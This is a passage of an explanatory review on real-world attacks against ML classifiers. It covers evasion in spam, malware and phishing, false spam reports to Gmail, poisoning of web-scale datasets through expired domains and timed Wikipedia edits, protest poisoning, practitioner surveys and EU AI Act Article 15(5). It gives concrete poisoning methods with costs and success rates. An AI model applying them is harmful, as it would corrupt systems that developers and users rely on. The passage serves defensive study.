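Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually on classifiers they had trained or downloaded. Their experiments show what an attacker with a given kind of access could do, but not whether real attackers have that access and choose to use it. Much of the evidence on that question comes from the companies that run deployed systems.

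### Evasion in spam, malware and phishing

Real adversaries routinely evade classifiers. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's work against abuse, describes a spammer who noticed that if an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable domain names, hoping that the filter would count them in the email's favour. Adding "meeting" to a watch advertisement works the same way, but hidden words can't spoil the advertisement, so the spammer can add as many as the email will hold.

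Malware authors can buy evasion as a service. Bursztein describes underground sites that test a file against all antivirus software, and automated tools that disguise malicious documents and are sold with a warranty that the documents will go undetected. A customer who keeps altering a file and testing it is running much the same search as EvadeML, without knowing how any of the detectors work. But antivirus products also use fixed signatures and hand-written rules, so not every file that gets through has evaded a learned classifier.

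The best-known evidence on phishing comes from a group of academic and industry researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) presented three case studies of real-world systems with the help of large companies, and released screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages. In *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, two members of the group, Anderson and Roundy (2023), counted 11 evasion tactics that phishers were using at the time. Such tactics can be as simple as leaving the logo off a page, so that a detector that identifies brands by their logos has nothing to compare. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, also cite analyses of real pages, along with academic studies, as evidence that phishing detectors can be evaded.

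Miao and colleagues (2023) attacked the phishing detector that Google uses for web browsing warnings. The detector produced more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. A phishing page has to get past two classifiers to avoid a warning. Miao and colleagues found that a technique published against an older version of the detector still worked against one of the two, a logistic regression. The study does not show that phishers were using the technique.

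### Whether real attackers use gradients

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* overstates what Apruzzese and colleagues found. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify an attacker who computes gradients to craft real attacks. The finding is useful because thousands of papers had reported vulnerabilities over a decade, many of them found with gradients. But people can seldom tell from an evasive file or web page how its maker found it, so some gradient attacks could have gone unrecognised.

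There are good reasons to expect few gradient-based attacks in network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's parameters, and that these detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one without affecting others. The paper considers blind changes more practical, since they require neither queries nor knowledge of the model, and concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit in this field.

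That conclusion is less convincing for malware, because a malware author can often obtain the detector and test files against it in private. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which positions in a file to change and to what values, then tried several candidates and kept the best. The paper accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but assumes that they could run a similar search by picking candidates at random. The gradient identifies the promising positions, so an attacker without it would probably need more attempts, but the errors that the attack looks for would still be there.

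### False reports against Gmail's spam filter

Bursztein also gives the clearest account of real poisoning. Gmail users can report whether a message is spam, and he writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew the filter. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts of this kind.

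These spammers have better access than most poisoners in the research literature, because they both write the messages and label them. In the small spam filter, 300 watch advertisements labeled "legitimate" were enough to cancel the weight of "watch". Gmail's filter learns from far more mail, and Bursztein doesn't report how far the false reports moved it or how much spam got through as a result. His account is good evidence that people with money at stake try poisoning on a large scale, but little evidence of how often they succeed.

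As countermeasures, he recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, so that a small group cannot supply much of the data. He also recommends running a newly trained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it correctly classifies a curated "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content. Such a dataset should reveal a broad shift towards accepting spam, but probably not a backdoor.

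Bursztein separately describes false reports against legitimate content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to hurt CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. He also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. These cases resemble that of the retailer who wants a filter to block a rival's mail. Such abuse counts as poisoning only if a classifier learns from the reports. A system that lowers an app's rank directly because of bad ratings can be abused without any learning.

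### Buying a share of a web dataset

Poisoning looks easy when developers train on data from the web, because the examples come from millions of strangers. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers had written hundreds of papers assuming attackers had access to the training data, without asking how they would get it, and found two ways they could.

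The first exploits the way many large image datasets are distributed. The maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each, but not the images themselves, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. By then, some of the domain names will have expired because their owners stopped paying for them, and whoever buys one can decide which images its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different images at the same address. The buyer can't change the captions, which are part of the published list.

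The table shows the share of each of four datasets that an attacker could have bought. The last column is that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Year of release | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Images available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
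| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for less than $60 a year by buying the expired domains that hosted them. The newer COYO-700M list took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

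To test whether so small a share could do harm, Carlini and colleagues poisoned their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all from domains that were for sale for a combined $1,000. They then trained a model that matches images with captions and used it as a classifier. The poison made it assign a chosen image to the wrong class in 60% of cases. A second version of the attack, meant to make an explicit-content filter flag a chosen image, worked more than 90% of the time.

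Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets, but their server returned an error message instead of an image. Over six months, its logs recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To check whether anyone had already carried out the attack, they searched for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was only showing advertisements, and none in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used this method on CC-3M, and weaker evidence for the much larger LAION-400M.

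The second method uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and an edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if someone reverts it a minute later. The English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month and copies the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. Roughly a third of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues examined came more than an hour after the edit. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from these figures that an attacker who edited each article once, at the best moment, could get malicious text into 6.5% of articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on such a scale.

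Each method has a partial remedy. A dataset's maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does, so that users can discard images that no longer match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But websites often resize or re-encode images for innocent reasons. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded more than half of the usable data. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions from trusted moderators before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would catch 90% of malicious edits instead of 50%.

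### Poisoning as protest and as protection

Spammers poison training data covertly, but by 2026 some people were doing so openly. Although they mostly target language models and image generators rather than classifiers, their case helps test whether "adversary" fits everyone who makes training data unrepresentative.

*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026. Poison Fountain asks website owners to hide links to its data in their pages, so that programs collecting text for AI companies will pick up the data. According to an insider, the data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's website says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore notes that it is unclear how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter the data out.

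A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews describes one success, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary said Donald Trump had died of rabies. This does not show that anyone changed a model's training data, because a search summary can repeat false pages that the system has just retrieved. If that happened here, the attack was closer to corrupting a retrieval store than to ordinary poisoning.

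Artists have a narrower aim. An article from The Conversation, reposted on SoylentNews as *is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, describes Glaze and Nightshade as tools artists use to make their images unusable as training data. Silverer, a tool from Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, alters personal photographs to keep them out of deepfakes. The article compares data poisoning to earlier sabotage by workers, such as farm workers who broke machinery. It says 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of AI models of any size. This overstates the finding by Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents planted a backdoor rather than causing the general damage these protesters want.

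Poison Fountain's members are adversaries by the definition used here, even if their cause is good, because they want the errors and can influence the data. Whether artists who poison their pictures are adversaries depends on what they want. Many would presumably be satisfied if developers left their pictures out, and they gain from the model's errors only because the threat of errors may keep developers away. These artists are closer to the qualified loan applicant, who manipulates a score to get a correct decision, than to a spammer, who gains nothing from being left out of the training set. They also have a reason to announce the poison, which a spammer would want to hide.

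A developer who trains on the pictures without permission gets the same unrepresentative data either way, so the distinction doesn't change the mathematics. It does matter for the response, because asking permission would remove the artist's reason to poison but would not stop the spammer.

Critics of the movement have two main objections. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage", and someone who poisons a public web page can't choose who trains on it. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that manipulating AI systems can be easy, citing a top-hatted, Cantonese-speaking cat that Google's AI search summaries described as real. But he doubts that such tricks amount to resistance against the exploitation of creative work. His doubt seems justified for jokes like the cat, which fool a system without making it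 harder to use an artist's pictures. It applies less to tools that protect particular images, if they work.

### What practitioners fear and what they expose

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, who gave poisoning an average rating of 2.37 and evasion 1.99. Backdoors came third at 1.76. This agrees with the earlier survey, in which practitioners named poisoning as their top concern. However, the difference between poisoning and evasion is borderline significant (p = 0.05) and small compared with how much respondents disagreed.

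Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asking what outsiders could access. The percentages below don't add up to 100 because some participants didn't answer and others allowed access only within the company.

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Not accessible |
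|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Inputs to the finished model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |

Direct access for evasion is therefore about six times as common as direct access for poisoning, although practitioners fear poisoning more. A backdoor usually requires access to both training data and inputs, which only 4.7% of the participants gave outsiders. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion.

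Poisoning is more plausible than these figures suggest because attackers can also reach training data indirectly. Among participants whose training data were not accessible, about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources, where an attacker might change the data before collection, while another 47% used no public data. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, which could already contain a backdoor.

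Grosse and colleagues also found that research tends to assume a middle range of attacker access that is rare in practice. The attacks in 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered 10–30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. Most of the participants' projects, however, drew either a large share of their data from public sources or none. Attacks in black-box evasion papers most often needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range, and more allowed fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number.

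Grosse and colleagues cite their own earlier survey, which recorded cases of practitioners encountering both poisoning and evasion. They describe the number of known AI security incidents as low.

### Why reported incidents are a poor guide

Successful poisoning is harder to notice than successful evasion, so it may be less rare than the known incidents suggest. Evasion leaves behind a misclassified input. When spam reaches an inbox, for example, the user can report it, and an analyst can inspect the message and find the hidden domain names. A poisoned classifier can still pass its accuracy tests, and the altered examples may be among millions that nobody will look at again.

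Suppose that 100 evasion attacks and 100 poisoning attacks succeed in a year, and that investigators discover half of the evasions and 2% of the poisonings. Incident reports would then list 50 evasions and two poisonings, and evasion would look 25 times as common. These discovery rates are invented, but nobody can correct the reported figures without knowing the real rates, and nobody knows them.

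Investigators may also misclassify the same incident. If the small filter delivers a watch advertisement containing "qzx7", its owner will probably assume that the spammer evaded the filter by adding a nonsense word. Only a search of the training data would reveal the ten harmless mails that planted the backdoor. Some successful poisoning could therefore be recorded as evasion.

The poisoning attempts that people notice are probably the clumsy ones. Mass false reports to Gmail stand out because of their volume, but ten well-chosen examples would not. Protesters who publicise what they do are even easier to count. Evasion can also go unnoticed, and malware that gets past a detector may run for years undetected, but it at least leaves a file that someone could find.

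Carlini and colleagues could search for earlier attacks on CC-3M only because they still had the original images to compare with the current ones. Developers who keep a copy of their training data, with a record of where each example came from, can run similar searches later. Without such a record, the absence of known poisoning is very weak evidence that the data are clean.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

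The European Union's AI Act requires protection against both attacks in "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines by their purpose. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* (April 2026 copy) requires these systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It also lists specific threats that providers must take measures against "where appropriate".

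| Term in Article 15(5) | How the article describes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set" | Adding mislabelled mail to a filter's training set |
| Model poisoning | attacks on "pre-trained components used in training" | The backdoored traffic-sign network that a user downloads and retrains |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | Adding "meeting" to a watch advertisement |

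The list also covers confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Because the article names poisoning and evasion separately, a provider exposed to both can't comply by testing against adversarial examples alone. The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the attacks. Detection and response matter most for poisoning because it can go unnoticed for a long time.

Article 15(5) requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but it sets no minimum robust accuracy and no number of poisoned examples that a system must withstand. Technical standards should supply more detail, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider who follows the official standards will be presumed to conform. The standards are late, which is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives for amending the Act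 in July 2026.

After that amendment, the obligations for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the Annex III areas, and medical devices, toys and lifts among the Annex I products. Both dates will stay the same even if the standards are delayed again.

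Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for those that public authorities use. It isn't obvious whether routine retraining counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a credit classifier sold in 2027 could keep learning from new data for years without having to meet Article 15(5).

Most of the real attacks described above targeted spam filters, antivirus products and phishing detectors, and an ordinary spam filter does not seem to fall into any area Legal 500 lists. The article will mainly protect classifiers with much less public evidence of attacks, such as those that assess loan applicants.

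Article 15 places duties on the providers of AI systems but does not settle what happens to attackers. The Conversation's article suggests that individuals who poison data may face criminal penalties under American or British computer misuse laws and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service, but it describes their legal position as unclear. An artist who alters pictures on a personal website has not broken into anything, and it is hard to say whether the artist is an "unauthorised third party" when the developer took the pictures from that website.
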